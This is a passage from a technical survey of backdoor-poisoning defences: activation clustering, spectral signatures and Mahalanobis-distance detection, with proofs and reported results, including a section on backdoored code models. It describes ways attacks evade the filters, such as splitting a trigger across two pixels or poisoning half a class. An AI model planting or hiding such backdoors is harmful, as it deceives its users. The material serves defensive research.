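**Silhouette score.** This score measures how well two clusters fit the data. For each point, let a be its average distance to the other points in its own cluster and b its average distance to the points in the other cluster. The point's score is

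s = (b − a) / max(a, b),

and the score for the label is the average over all its points. If a is 4 and b is 5, for instance, the point scores 0.2. A high average suggests two real groups, and the defender treats the smaller one as poison.

Chen and colleagues ran all three tests on poisoned and clean versions of ten classes, nine of them images and one film reviews. Four cases show how the tests can agree or conflict:

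| Images under the label | Smaller cluster | Silhouette score | Retraining score l/p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit 0, 15% poisoned | 15% | 0.21 | 0.01 |
| Digit 0, clean | 47% | 0.08 | 15.18 |
| Warning signs, 30% poisoned | 29% | 0.09 | 0 |
| Digits 7, 8 and 9 merged, clean | 30% | 0.11 | 23.74 |

Suppose the defender flags clusters smaller than 20% and silhouette scores above 0.12. For the digit 0, both tests give the right answer. The poisoned version has a 15% cluster and scores 0.21, while the clean version splits almost evenly and scores 0.08.

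Both tests miss the poisoned warning signs. Raising the size limit to 35% would catch them but also flag the clean merged digits. Lowering the silhouette threshold to 0.08 would also flag both, since the clean digits score higher than the poisoned signs. Only the retraining score separates the two cases clearly.

### Why the silhouette threshold is fragile

Eight of the ten poisoned classes had silhouette scores between 0.13 and 0.33. The other two scored 0.10 and 0.09, and the clean classes scored between 0.07 and 0.11. A threshold of 0.12 therefore misses two poisoned classes and flags no clean ones. A threshold low enough to catch all ten would also flag five of the ten clean classes.

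Chen and colleagues suggest a threshold between 0.10 and 0.15, or a better one based on trusted clean data if the defender has any. Even a threshold based on clean data would not have helped with the warning signs, which scored 0.09 both with and without poison.

A rough calculation shows why the scores are so close together. If each of the ten components has variance 1, and one of them depends only on whether an image has the patch, the gap between patched and clean images on that component is 1/√(ε(1 − ε)), or 2.8 when ε is 15%. The other nine components vary within both groups, so two images from the same group are typically about √18 = 4.2 apart, and two from different groups about √(18 + 2.8²) = 5.1 apart.

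Even this perfect separation gives a silhouette score of only about 0.17, which falls to 0.11 at ε = 30%. A clean bell-shaped cloud split through the middle scores about 0.06, so there is little room for a threshold. Real activations can score higher, as the 0.33 for one digit shows, but the calculation is consistent with the low score for warning signs with 30% poison.

The threshold also transfers badly to other data. In *Reverse Engineering Imperceptible Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks*, Xiang, Miller and Kesidis (2020) measured silhouette scores for clean CIFAR-10 images in four architectures. The highest score in each was between 0.23 and 0.52, so a threshold of 0.15 would have raised false alarms in all four. They used PCA instead of ICA, which may account for part of the difference. To avoid false alarms on a wide residual network, they raised the threshold to 0.52, but the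 test then missed more than half of their 18 attacks.

Retraining was far more reliable in the original experiments. The score l/p was at most 0.13 for poisoned clusters and at least 3.54 for clean ones, so the default threshold of 1 classified all of them correctly. The test measures whether a model trained on the other images predicts the cluster's label, and does not depend on how far apart the clusters are.

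However, it needs a cluster that is mostly poison. If many patched images remain in the training set, the new network can learn the backdoor again and give the removed images their false label. As Xiang and colleagues point out, it also takes a lot of compute, because testing both clusters of every class means training 20 networks for CIFAR-10 and 400 for Tiny ImageNet.

### Natural subgroups

Images with the same label can differ widely, and k-means might split them by those differences instead of separating the poisoned images from the clean ones. Chen and colleagues tested this with the merged class of 7s, 8s and 9s. When the poisoned images were made from 6s alone, accuracy was 99.93%, about the same as when they were made from 4s, 5s and 6s. The method also reached 100% accuracy on the warning signs, a varied class that includes pedestrian crossings, road dips and traffic lights, with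 poisoned images made from both stop signs and speed limit signs.

Their explanation is again that the network had no reason to keep 7s, 8s and 9s apart once they shared a label.

Networks can preserve differences that their labels don't require. Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023), in *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, merged the ten CIFAR-10 classes into five pairs, such as automobiles with frogs, and trained a ResNet-18 on the five labels. Each pair still formed two clusters in the last hidden layer, even after 1,000 epochs. The researchers reduced the representations to two dimensions with t-SNE and split each pair with k-means. A linear classifier trained on the cluster labels reached more than 93% accuracy on the original ten classes, about as good as ordinary training.

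This weakens the explanation for the merged-digit result, although not the result itself. A patch can still produce a larger gap than the one between natural subgroups, as it evidently did on MNIST. But MNIST digits are simple and the experiments used large shares of poisoned data, so the result does not show that a patch would also produce the larger gap in a varied class of photographs.

Xiang and colleagues found cases on CIFAR-10 where activation clustering failed. In one experiment, they added a trigger that changed only a few pixels to 60 images from each of the nine non-target classes, so ε was about 10%, and told the defender which class was poisoned. Activation clustering found 92.6% of the poison and wrongly flagged 0.1% of the clean target images with a wide residual network, but found only 60.0% and wrongly flagged 42.7% with a narrower one. They attribute such failures to patched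 images lying too close to the clean ones, so k-means splits the class by its natural variation.

Finding most of the poisoned images did not always stop the attack either. In the wide network, the filter missed about 40 of the 540 poisoned images, and the attack still succeeded 55.4% of the time after retraining.

Retraining may not resolve the ambiguity when a natural subgroup differs greatly from the rest of its class. Suppose k-means separates all the frogs from the automobiles in a class that combines them. A network retrained without the frogs would have only automobiles as examples of that label, and would probably assign many frogs to classes containing other animals. The score l/p could then fall below 1 even though every label was correct. The clean merged digits passed the test, but k-means had split that class 30/70, and nothing indicates that the removed cluster contained every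 example of one digit.

*Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) argues that a defender cannot distinguish a trigger from a natural feature without strong assumptions about the data. Its example is a tennis ball, which can change the predictions of a classifier trained on unmodified ImageNet photographs. A clustering method might correctly find the images with tennis balls, but the clusters alone would not show whether an attacker had added the balls.

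*Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) found a similar problem with the silhouette test when it examined patterns that act like triggers in unpoisoned networks. Many sets of only clean images scored higher than sets that included images with these patterns.

### Later evaluations

Evaluations that use activation clustering as a baseline often omit its most reliable test, which requires retraining. The implementation in BackdoorBench reduces activations with PCA and tests clusters by size, distance or silhouette score. Another implementation, documented in *training filtering*, uses ICA by default and offers the same kinds of test. A poor result can therefore occur either because the clustering failed to separate poisoned examples from clean ones or because the test chose the wrong cluster.

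On standard BadNets attacks, the method can still perform well. *NCCR* (2025) gives it detection scores of 0.9915 on CIFAR-10 and 0.9991 on the German traffic signs. Tamang (2026), in *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection*, tested it with a white 3-by-3-pixel patch, a small residual network and a size limit of 35%. On CIFAR-10, it behaved very differently as the poison increased:

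| Share of dataset poisoned | Approximate ε | Attack success rate | Poison found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9% | 91.7% | 91.6% |
| 5% | 33% | 96.5% | 96.0% |
| 10% | 50% | 97.2% | 0% |

At the highest rate, ε = 50%, the method flagged no images in any class in any of five training runs. Even a perfect split between clean and poisoned images would have left no cluster below the 35% limit. Tamang did not check whether k-means had separated the two groups.

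The same limit caused false alarms on clean CIFAR-10 data in two of the five runs, which flagged 1,731 and 1,499 images. The cause is unknown, but one clean class splitting roughly 35/65 or 30/70 would produce these numbers. On a set of chest X-rays, where ε never exceeded 28%, the method found at least 99.5% of the poisoned images on average and raised no false alarms on clean data.

*FLARE* tested activation clustering with 10% of the dataset poisoned. On CIFAR-10 with a single target class, the method found 99.54% of the BadNets images and flagged no clean ones, although it flagged 7.31% of the images in an unpoisoned dataset. On Tiny ImageNet, it found none of the poisoned images. Poisoning 10% of that dataset puts about 10,000 patched images under the target label with only 500 clean ones, so treating the smaller cluster as poison will flag the clean images.

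When the attacker instead relabelled patched images from every class as the next class, activation clustering found only 0.04% of the poisoned images on CIFAR-10. Chen and colleagues used the same labelling scheme on MNIST, also with 10% of each label poisoned, and the method was almost perfect. Their result therefore does not carry over to a deeper network trained on photographs.

The method also flagged 10.02% of the clean images in that test. Flagging the same share at random would have caught about 10% of the poison, so the chosen clusters contained less poison than a random selection would. K-means may have separated some of the poison, and the method may then have chosen the wrong cluster.

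Detection also depends on how strongly the network has learned the trigger. In *Reliable Poisoned Sample Detection against Backdoor Attacks Enhanced by Sharpness Aware Minimization*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) compared strong and weak versions of BadNets and of an attack that blends a pattern into the whole image. The average AUROC of activation clustering and a related detector fell from about 0.98 on the strong versions to between 0.68 and 0.74 on the weak ones. Across several attacks and detectors, AUROC correlated at 0.71 with how much the trigger changed the activations of the most affected neurons.

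By late 2026, some studies no longer used activation clustering as a baseline. *SCR* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares its method with eight other detectors, but not with activation clustering. The method uses a few clean images per class to account for ordinary variation, then looks for a shift shared by many images, which addresses the problem of natural subgroups more directly. Others still use activation clustering as one part of a larger defence. *SCRUB-FL* (2026), for example, runs it alongside spectral signatures and treats an image as suspicious if either method flags it.

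## Spectral signatures

Activation clustering requires the defender to decide whether either cluster is poisoned. Tran and colleagues avoid that decision by giving every image an outlier score and deleting a fixed number of the highest-scoring images under each label.

### The algorithm

1. Train a network on the suspect dataset and choose one of its later layers.
2. For each label, compute the representation h of every image, subtract the label's mean representation h̄, and stack the results as the rows of a matrix M.
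3. Find v, the top right singular vector of M. This is the label's principal direction, as a vector of length one.
4. Give each image the score τ = ((h − h̄) · v)², its squared distance from the mean along v.
5. Under each label, delete the images with the highest scores. The number to delete is 1.5 times the largest number of poisoned images that the defender expects.
6. Train a new network from scratch on the remaining images.

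The defender does not know which label the attacker chose, so the rule deletes the same number of images from every class. If the defender expects up to 250 poisoned images in CIFAR-10, the rule deletes 375 per class, or 3,750 in total. At least 3,500 of these are clean, or 7% of the clean data. The networks that Tran and colleagues retrained still classified 92.2% to 93.0% of clean test images correctly, so CIFAR-10 seems to have more images than the networks need to reach this accuracy.

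The defender also has to guess how many images are poisoned. If the guess is 100 but the attacker has added 250, the rule deletes 150 images and leaves at least 100 poisoned ones, however good the scores are. If the guess is too high, the rule deletes more clean images than necessary. The *art.defences.detector.poison* module in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox has a default expected poison share of 33% and a default multiplier of 1.5, so it flags about half of the images.

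### Why the top direction can reveal the patch

Suppose a fraction ε of the images under the target label is poisoned. The clean images have covariance Σ_D, the poisoned images have covariance Σ_W, and Δ is the shift between their means. The overall mean then lies between the two means, εΔ from the clean mean and (1 − ε)Δ from the poisoned mean.

These two offsets add to the variation within the groups. Weighting each squared offset by the size of its group gives (1 − ε)ε² + ε(1 − ε)² = ε(1 − ε), so the covariance of the whole class is

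Σ_F = (1 − ε)Σ_D + εΣ_W + ε(1 − ε)ΔΔᵀ.

Along a unit vector u, the last term adds a variance of ε(1 − ε)(u · Δ)², which is largest along Δ and zero perpendicular to it. If the shift is large enough, the direction of greatest variance turns towards Δ, and the poisoned images lie far from the mean along that direction.

In the earlier cigar example, a patched cluster 4 units away was too close to change v, the direction of greatest variance. For v to point across the cigar at ε = 4.8%, the cluster must raise the variance in that direction from 1 to more than 9, which requires a gap of 13.3 units. Whitening the clean data first would remove this problem, but the defender would need to know the clean covariance.

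### A sufficient condition and its proof

Tran and colleagues prove a lemma about how large a shift is enough. Let σ² be an upper limit on the variance of either group in any direction. Their condition is

‖Δ‖² ≥ 6σ²/ε.

If it holds, there is a distance t such that, measured along v, less than a fraction ε of the clean images lie farther than t from the overall mean and less than a fraction ε of the poisoned images lie closer than t.

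The proof first shows that v must point largely along Δ. The variance along Δ is at least ε(1 − ε)‖Δ‖², and the variance along v can't be smaller, because v is the direction of greatest variance. The variation within the two groups supplies at most σ² of the variance along v, so the shift must supply the rest:

ε(1 − ε)(v · Δ)² ≥ ε(1 − ε)‖Δ‖² − σ².

Substituting the condition and using ε < 1/2 gives (v · Δ)² ≥ (2/3)‖Δ‖² ≥ 4σ²/ε. The two centres are therefore at least 2σ/√ε apart along v.

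The second step uses Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for any distribution with a finite variance. At most a fraction ε of each group can lie more than σ/√ε from its own centre along v. The centres are at least twice that distance apart, so the bulks of the two groups do not overlap.

But the scores measure distance from the overall mean, regardless of which side an image is on. The poisoned centre is (1 − ε)|v · Δ| from the mean and the clean centre is ε|v · Δ| from it, so the two distances differ by only (1 − 2ε)|v · Δ|. The published proof omits the factor 1 − 2ε. With the factor restored, the constant 6 is still enough at ε = 4.8%, but for the same argument to work, the constant must be about 7 at 9.1% and 17 at 25%. Tran and colleagues describe their constants as somewhat arbitrary, and the correction matters little when ε is small.

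With 250 poisoned and 5,000 clean images, the guarantee allows up to 238 clean images to lie beyond t. If all of them scored higher than the poisoned images, the 375 deletions would remove only 137 of the 250 poisoned images. Chebyshev's inequality allows for much heavier tails than most real data have, so the filter can do far better than this.

The lemma also applies to whole distributions rather than finite samples. A version for finite samples raises the constant to 10 and requires on the order of d log(n)/ε images, where d is the number of activations and n is the number of images. For 4,096 activations and 5,250 images, that expression is about 740,000. The theory explains why the method can work but does not guarantee that it will on CIFAR-10.

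### Comparing the formula with measured values

Tran and colleagues publish enough measurements to check the covariance formula, though they do not check it themselves. For two attacks, they report how far the class mean moved when they added the poison, and the largest singular values before and after. One is the grey-pixel attack on airplanes, and the other adds a brown pixel to automobiles and labels them "cat".

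The following calculation assumes 500 poisoned images in each attack, as in the paper's plots, so ε is 1/11. It also assumes that the reported values are singular values of the centred data matrix M, as the main text indicates, although the caption refers to the covariance matrix. A singular value s of M then corresponds to a variance of s²/n.

Adding the airplanes moved the mean by 6.194. The mean moves by ε‖Δ‖, so ‖Δ‖ is about 68. The shift alone contributes a variance of ε(1 − ε)‖Δ‖² ≈ 384, which puts the top singular value at no less than √(5,500 × 384) ≈ 1,453. The measured value was 1,613. There is also a ceiling if the patched images vary no more in any direction than the clean images do in their widest one:

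| | Birds with patched airplanes | Cats with patched automobiles |
|---|---|---|
| Movement of the class mean | 6.194 | 7.343 |
| Implied gap ‖Δ‖ | 68 | 81 |
| Lowest possible top singular value | 1,453 | 1,722 |
| Measured top singular value | 1,613 | 1,884 |
| Highest possible top singular value | 1,918 | 2,026 |
| Gap that the lemma requires | 137 | 117 |

Both measured values fall inside the predicted range, and the alternative assumptions fit worse. With 250 patched airplanes, the lowest possible value would be 2,007, well above the measured one. If the figures came from the covariance matrix, the patched automobiles would need more than four times the variance of the clean cats.

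The gap for the airplanes is only half of what the lemma requires, yet the filter missed only 7 of the 500 poisoned images in what appears to be the same attack. The lemma's condition is therefore sufficient but not necessary. The filter could still succeed because the measured variances imply that the airplanes' centre is at least 48 units from the birds' centre along v, or 2.8 standard deviations of the birds in their widest direction. For the automobiles and cats, the same calculation gives at least 5.1 standard deviations.

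### Results on CIFAR-10

For their main experiments, Tran and colleagues used a ResNet and patches that were a single pixel, an X or an L. They chose four of the eight source and target pairs by hand and four at random, and gave most patches random shapes, positions and colours. They took representations from the second-to-last residual unit, where the filter removed the most poison on average. A defender could not choose a layer this way without knowing which images were poisoned.

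Their full results cover 18 backdoors on each network:

| Network | Poisoned images added | Backdoors with all poison removed | Most poisoned images left |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 250 | 9 of 18 | 57 |
| ResNet | 500 | 11 of 18 | 7 |
| VGG | 500 | 13 of 18 | 23 |

In all 36 ResNet runs, the attack success rate after retraining was at most 1.5 percentage points above the rate for a network trained only on clean data. In 16 of the 18 VGG runs, it was at most 0.4 points above the clean network's rate. In the other two, which had the most poison left, the accuracy and attack success after retraining match ResNet results to the last digit, which suggests a copying error.

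The filter missed the most poisoned images when the backdoor was weakest. With 250 poisoned images on the ResNet, there were five cases where it left more than one of them in the training set, and in all five the attack success rate before filtering was below 90%. A network that responds weakly to a patch probably also produces a smaller mean shift. This partly helps the defender, because the attacks that leave the most poisoned images behind also need the most to succeed.

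A later test on the same dataset was less favourable. In *SPECTRE*, Hayase, Kong and colleagues (2021) attacked a 32-layer ResNet with a one-pixel patch on trucks labelled "deer". With 500 poisoned images, the filter reduced attack success from 94.2% to 0.4%. With 250, it reduced attack success only from 89.0% to 88.0%, whereas in Tran and colleagues' tests it had stopped every attack of that size. The two studies used different classes and pixels, which may explain part of the difference.

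Hayase and colleagues attribute such failures to the problem in the cigar example. The patch often shifts the representations in a direction where clean images vary little, so the direction of greatest variance reflects ordinary differences between clean images.

An attacker can also exploit the method's reliance on a single direction. Hayase and colleagues tested an attack that divides the poisoned images into two groups, marks each group with a different pixel, and uses both pixels to trigger the backdoor. If the two pixels shift the representations in perpendicular directions, each direction accounts for only about half of the added variance. With 500 poisoned images in total, the attack succeeded 98.7% of the time before filtering and 91.4% afterwards.

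### When half of the class is poisoned

Increasing the poisoned fraction ε adds variance along Δ as long as ε is below one half, but it also moves the overall mean towards the poisoned images. At ε = 1/2, the mean lies midway between the two centres, so squared distance from it doesn't separate the two groups, however large the gap between them. Beyond one half, clean images tend to receive the higher scores.

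This probably explains the drop in AUROC that Tamang reports for spectral signatures on CIFAR-10, from 0.934 with 1% of the dataset poisoned to 0.545 with 10% poisoned, when poison made up half of the target class. Tamang does not explain the drop.

Part of the decline comes from the way Tamang calculated the AUROC. He replaced each score with its rank within its class and then pooled the classes. Every clean class has top-ranked images of its own, so even a detector that separates the target class perfectly scores below 1. The last column below removes this effect, using the reported AUROC and the class sizes to work out how well the scores separate poisoned from clean images within the target class:

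| Dataset | Share of dataset poisoned | Approximate ε | Reported AUROC | Implied AUROC within the target class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1% | 9% | 0.934 | 0.97 |
| CIFAR-10 | 5% | 33% | 0.811 | 0.94 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10% | 50% | 0.545 | 0.58 |
| Chest X-rays | 1% | 4% | 0.986 | 1.00 |
| Chest X-rays | 5% | 16% | 0.940 | 1.00 |
| Chest X-rays | 10% | 28% | 0.894 | 0.99 |

On the chest X-rays, the scores ranked poisoned images above clean ones almost perfectly at every poisoning rate. On CIFAR-10, the ranking was good at ε = 33% and failed only at 50%, as the geometry predicts.

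### Natural subgroups and the "pets" experiment

Two of the four NeurIPS reviewers of the paper by Tran and colleagues objected that a clean class may contain distinct groups, such as bears, dogs and cats in a class of mammals. The differences between those groups could then determine v, and the method would score images by species instead of by the patch.

In the covariance formula, two equal subgroups whose centres are a distance g apart add a variance of g²/4 along the line between them, and the poison adds ε(1 − ε)‖Δ‖² along Δ. If the two shifts are perpendicular and the remaining variation is the same in both directions, the patch dominates only when ‖Δ‖, the distance between the centres of the poisoned and clean images, exceeds about 2.3g at ε = 4.8%, or 1.7g at 9.1%.

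In the published paper, Tran and colleagues report an experiment relevant to the objection. They merged the cats and dogs of CIFAR-10 into one class, "pets", and added patched images of automobiles with that label. They tested four patches at two poisoning levels. Before filtering, attack success ranged from 89.8% to 99.7%. In all eight runs, the filter removed every poisoned image, and attack success after retraining was at most 0.3%.

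They also reversed the attack by labelling patched pet images "automobile". The filter left at most six poisoned images, and retraining again reduced attack success to 0.3% or less. These runs are a weaker test of the objection, because the poisoned images came from the merged class and the target class was an ordinary one.

The experiment shows that the method can still work when a class contains two groups, but cats and dogs are among the most similar classes in CIFAR-10. One reviewer remained unconvinced after the researchers replied, noting that they had not tested harmless outliers or classes with strongly separate groups. The reviewer argued that dog breeds form a spectrum, so a chihuahua is not really an outlier among dogs even though it looks very different from a Great Dane.

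Small natural subgroups are a harder case than the equal halves of "pets". If 250 birds photographed against an unusual background differ from the other birds as much as patched airplanes do, they add the same term to the covariance and receive the same high scores. The filter would delete them, and overall accuracy might hardly change even if the new network became worse at recognising such birds.

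*Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* assumes that the backdoor is the strongest feature in the training data, rather than that poisoned images are outliers. It uses this assumption to derive a detector with theoretical guarantees.

### How the settings affect detection in code models

Researchers have also applied spectral signatures to models that process computer code, where the trigger is a harmless change such as a renamed variable or a line that does nothing. In *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection*, Le, Le-Cong and colleagues (2025) tested how much the method's settings affect the results. Their models wrote short descriptions of Python functions, and the backdoor made them describe any function with the trigger as one that loads safely from the disk.

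Le and colleagues varied the number of top singular vectors used for scoring from 1 to 50, the model that supplied the representations, and the share of data removed. With three kinds of trigger and three poisoning rates, this gave 252 experiments. Earlier work on code usually scored examples with the top ten singular vectors and removed a share of the data equal to 1.5 times the poisoning rate. Le and colleagues call this setting suboptimal in six of the nine attack scenarios, although in their results the best setting gives lower attack success than the usual one in only five.

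Some of the differences between settings were very large. When the trigger varied from one example to another and 5% of the data was poisoned, attack success after filtering was 100% with the usual setting and 4.3% with the best one. When 10% was poisoned, attack success was 99.0% even with the best setting.

The number of directions mattered most when there was little poison. At a poisoning rate of 1%, average attack success after filtering was 97.8% with one to three directions and 10.8% with ten or more. This fits the covariance formula, since a smaller ε adds less variance along the trigger's direction, which then ranks lower among the directions of ordinary variation. At 5% and 10%, fewer directions worked slightly better on average, but the differences were well within the uncertainty.

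Le and colleagues also found that recall, the share of the poison that a filter removes, poorly predicted attack success after retraining. Their attacks succeeded every time with 1% of the data poisoned. If the attacker poisons 10% of the data and a filter deletes 15% of the data, including nine tenths of the poison, about 1.2% of the remaining data is still poisoned, which is enough to plant the backdoor again. The share of the remaining data that was clean predicted attack success much better, with a rank correlation of 0.76 against 0.31 for recall.

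A defender cannot calculate either figure without knowing which examples are poisoned. Le and colleagues found the best settings by retraining and then testing with the trigger, so their results show what the method could achieve with ideal tuning. They suggest estimating the poisoning rate first and choosing the number of directions accordingly. On a newer model, Qwen2.5-Coder, with 1% poison, using 50 directions instead of ten reduced attack success from 100% to 50% for one trigger and from 25% to 12.5% for another, but left it at 100% for the third. The method also depends on the presence of a trigger. Improta (2025), in *Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators*, found that it failed to isolate insecure code examples that contained none.

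## Mahalanobis distance from trusted clean inputs

Spectral signatures can miss a patch that shifts representations in a direction where clean images vary little, because the defender has no separate record of how clean images vary. A trusted set provides one. The defender runs the trusted inputs through the finished model and computes the mean μ and covariance Σ of their representations at some layer. A new input with representation h then gets the score

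D² = (h − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ),

where D is the Mahalanobis distance. The trusted inputs must really be clean, since patched ones would pull μ and Σ towards the patch and lower its score.

### Distance in units of clean variation

If the neurons vary independently, D² is the sum of their squared deviations, each divided by that neuron's clean variance. This measures each deviation in standard deviations instead of raw units. If the neurons are correlated, Σ⁻¹ also accounts for the correlations, and D² equals the squared Euclidean distance after whitening.

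Suppose a layer has two independent neurons with clean variances of 100 and 1, and the patch shifts the representation by (0, 5). This shift is five standard deviations along the second axis, so its squared Mahalanobis distance is 0²/100 + 5²/1 = 25. A shift of (5, 0) is only half a standard deviation along the first axis, so its squared distance is 0.25.

Ordinary distance from the mean hardly reveals this patch, because variation along the first axis swamps it. If the clean and triggered inputs form bell-shaped clouds of the same shape, the two scores compare as follows:

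| Score | Average for clean inputs | Average for triggered inputs | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared ordinary distance | 101 | 126 | 0.62 |
| Squared Mahalanobis distance | 2 | 27 | 0.999 |

The average squared distance for clean inputs is 2 because there are two neurons. In d dimensions, whitening gives each direction a variance of 1, so the expected squared distance is d. Equivalently, it is the trace of the d × d identity matrix Σ⁻¹Σ. This holds for any distribution with mean μ and covariance Σ. If the distribution is Gaussian, the standard deviation of the squared distance is √(2d).

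A layer with 512 neurons therefore gives clean inputs scores of about 512, with a standard deviation of 32. A patch that shifts the representation by five clean standard deviations still adds 25 on average, but this is now less than one standard deviation of the score, and the AUROC falls from 0.999 to about 0.71. A detector that measured only along the direction of the shift would still separate the two groups almost perfectly. Mahalanobis distance can be used when that direction is unknown, but it also adds up the ordinary variation in all the other directions. In 512 dimensions, the patch has to shift the representation by about ten clean standard deviations for the AUROC to reach 0.98.

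### One Gaussian or one per class

The simplest version fits a single Gaussian to all the trusted inputs, but its covariance includes the differences between classes. Suppose clean birds and clean airplanes are equally common and their centres are 20 units apart along the second axis in the example. The variance along that axis rises from 1 to 101. A patched image 5 units from the birds' centre, on the side facing the airplanes, is 5 units from the overall mean and contributes 0.25 to the score. A clean bird at the birds' centre contributes 0.99, so the patched image looks more normal than the bird.

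Fitting a Gaussian to each class avoids this. *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (Lee et al., 2018) computes a separate mean for each class and scores an input by its distance from the nearest one. A backdoor defender may do better to measure the distance from the predicted class's mean. If a patched airplane is labeled a bird but keeps many airplane features, it may lie close to the clean airplanes and seem normal by the nearest-mean score, even though it is far from the clean birds.

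Lee and colleagues use one covariance for all classes. Their justification starts from the logarithm of a Gaussian's density, which for class k is, up to a constant,

−½hᵀΣ⁻¹h + μₖᵀΣ⁻¹h − ½μₖᵀΣ⁻¹μₖ.

With a shared Σ, the first term is the same for every class and cancels when the classes are compared. The rest is linear in h with weights wₖ = Σ⁻¹μₖ, like the scores of a network's final layer. Lee and colleagues infer that a trained network's representations might follow such Gaussians. In their tests, assigning each image to the nearest class by Mahalanobis distance was about as accurate as using the network's own output.

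The match in form does not prove that the representations are Gaussian, but it does show that the final layer leaves out a term that Mahalanobis distance keeps. The cancelled term has no effect on the class probabilities, so an input can lie far from every class and still receive a confident label.

### Too few trusted inputs

A shared covariance also needs less data than a separate one for each class. With 1,000 trusted images in ten classes, each class has about 100 images, whose activations can vary in at most about 99 directions. In a layer with 512 neurons, the covariance of a single class therefore has no inverse. Pooling the deviations from all ten class means gives a covariance that can be inverted, though the estimate remains noisy.

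The usual remedy is shrinkage, which mixes the estimated covariance with a multiple of the identity matrix:

Σ_λ = (1 − λ)Σ + λ(tr Σ / d)I.

Here tr Σ / d is the average variance per neuron, and λ sets the strength of the mixing. Shrinkage makes the matrix invertible but reduces sensitivity in the directions where clean inputs vary least. In the two-neuron example, a λ of only 0.05 raises the smaller variance from 1 to about 3.5, which reduces the patch's contribution from 25 to 7.2. Measuring distance only along the directions of greatest variance would be worse, because dropping the second axis removes the patch's entire contribution.

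Some methods don't use a covariance matrix. *TED++* (Le, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compares an input with its nearest trusted neighbours at every layer. If the input is farther from them than the normal spacing between clean inputs allows, it gets the worst possible rank for that layer. A second model, fitted to clean inputs, then tests whether the whole sequence of ranks is unusual. *TED++* reports near-perfect detection with five trusted images per class. An earlier method, TED, uses neighbour ranks without the distance limit, and its AUROC on CIFAR-10 was below 0.7 with fewer than 100 trusted images.

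### Combining layers and setting a threshold

The defender can score one layer or add up the scores of several, and the best layer varies with the attack. Lee and colleagues use a weighted sum and learn the weights by training a small classifier on validation examples, which gives layers with little useful information weights near zero. A backdoor defender usually has no triggered inputs to train this classifier on, and must use equal weights or tune them on some other kind of anomaly.

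Lee and colleagues also reduce the size of intermediate layers by averaging each filter's output over all positions in the image. This makes the covariance easier to estimate, but it may weaken the signal from a small patch. If the patch raises a filter's activation at one of 64 positions, the average rises by only 1/64 as much.

The defender needs a threshold above which to flag an input, and the dimension d is a poor guide to setting it. If the defender fits a Gaussian to 1,000 trusted inputs in 512 dimensions, the average score of those inputs is 511.5, whatever their distribution. If the data are Gaussian, new clean inputs average about 1,050, because the fitted covariance underestimates variation in some directions and its inverse exaggerates deviations there. A threshold based on the fitting data would flag almost every new clean input, so the defender has to set it using clean inputs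 held out from the fit.

A simple rule is to flag anything above the 95th percentile of the held-out scores. Xian, Wang and colleagues, in *A Unified Detection Framework for Inference-Stage Backdoor Defenses*, give a stricter rule that allows for chance in the held-out sample. To keep the false alarm rate at or below α with probability at least 1 − δ, the defender sets the threshold at the quantile

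1 − α + √(log(2/δ) / 2n),

where n is the number of held-out inputs. With n = 1,000 and both α and δ at 5%, this is the 99.3rd percentile, so only about seven of the 1,000 inputs lie above the threshold. Guaranteeing a false alarm rate of 1% with the same confidence takes more than 18,000 inputs. The guarantee assumes that future clean inputs come from the same distribution as the held-out ones. It does not say how many triggered inputs the detector will catch, which depends on the attack.

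### From unfamiliar images to backdoors

Lee and colleagues designed their score to detect any abnormal input, including out-of-distribution images, which come from a different source than the training data. In one test, they trained a 34-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 and showed it photographs of house numbers from the SVHN dataset. The plain score separated these from CIFAR-10 images with an AUROC of 0.939, compared with 0.899 for the network's highest class probability. Combining scores from several layers and slightly adjusting each image before scoring raised the AUROC to 0.991.

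Subedar, Ahuja and colleagues applied the same idea to BadNets patches in *Deep Probabilistic Models to Detect Data Poisoning Attacks* (2019). They used a four-pixel pattern on MNIST and a 4-by-4-pixel square on CIFAR-10, and relabelled patched images of each class as the next class. They fitted a probability distribution to each class's representations on half of a clean held-out set, then tested on the other half and on patched images. For Gaussians with a shared covariance, ranking inputs by their likelihood under a class is the same as ranking them by Mahalanobis distance from it.

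| Share of training data poisoned | AUROC on MNIST | AUROC on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.997 | 0.958 |
| 20% | 0.998 | 0.851 |
| 30% | 1.000 | 0.956 |
| 40% | 1.000 | 0.958 |
| 50% | 1.000 | 0.920 |

Every class was a target, so ε is about the same as the share of the training data that was poisoned. The CIFAR-10 results show no steady trend, and the low figure at 20% may be due to differences between training runs.

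Subedar and colleagues also classified each patched image by which class's fitted distribution matched it best. On MNIST, only 7% to 36% of the patched images best matched the attacker's target class. On CIFAR-10, 64% to 81% did, so most patched photographs were closer to the clean images of the target class than to those of any other class, but were still unusual for that class. This difference resembles the earlier one between Chen and colleagues' digits and Granziol's photographs.

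Fu, Veldanda and colleagues (2020), in *Detecting Backdoors in Neural Networks Using Novel Feature-Based Anomaly Detection*, used Lee and colleagues' score as a baseline. On an MNIST network with a small pixel pattern as the trigger, it missed 8.4% of triggered inputs and flagged 12.3% of clean ones. On two CIFAR-10 networks whose triggers combined two simple shapes, it missed no triggered inputs but flagged about 14% of clean ones. For all three traffic-sign networks, including one with a white square as the patch, Fu and colleagues report only that the method failed.

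Their own detector combines two tests. One checks for unusual values in three measures of the representation's length, and the other compares the network's label with the label from a new classifier trained on clean data. On the MNIST pixel pattern, the length test missed every triggered input, which is consistent with the overlapping vector lengths that Tran and colleagues observed.

### Functional attribution

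Keenan and colleagues test whether an input depends on the same weights as the trusted inputs, without using representations. Their method, functional attribution, makes many small random changes to the model's weights and records how the loss on each input rises and falls. For a new input, the loss measures how strongly the altered model still supports the label the original model gave.

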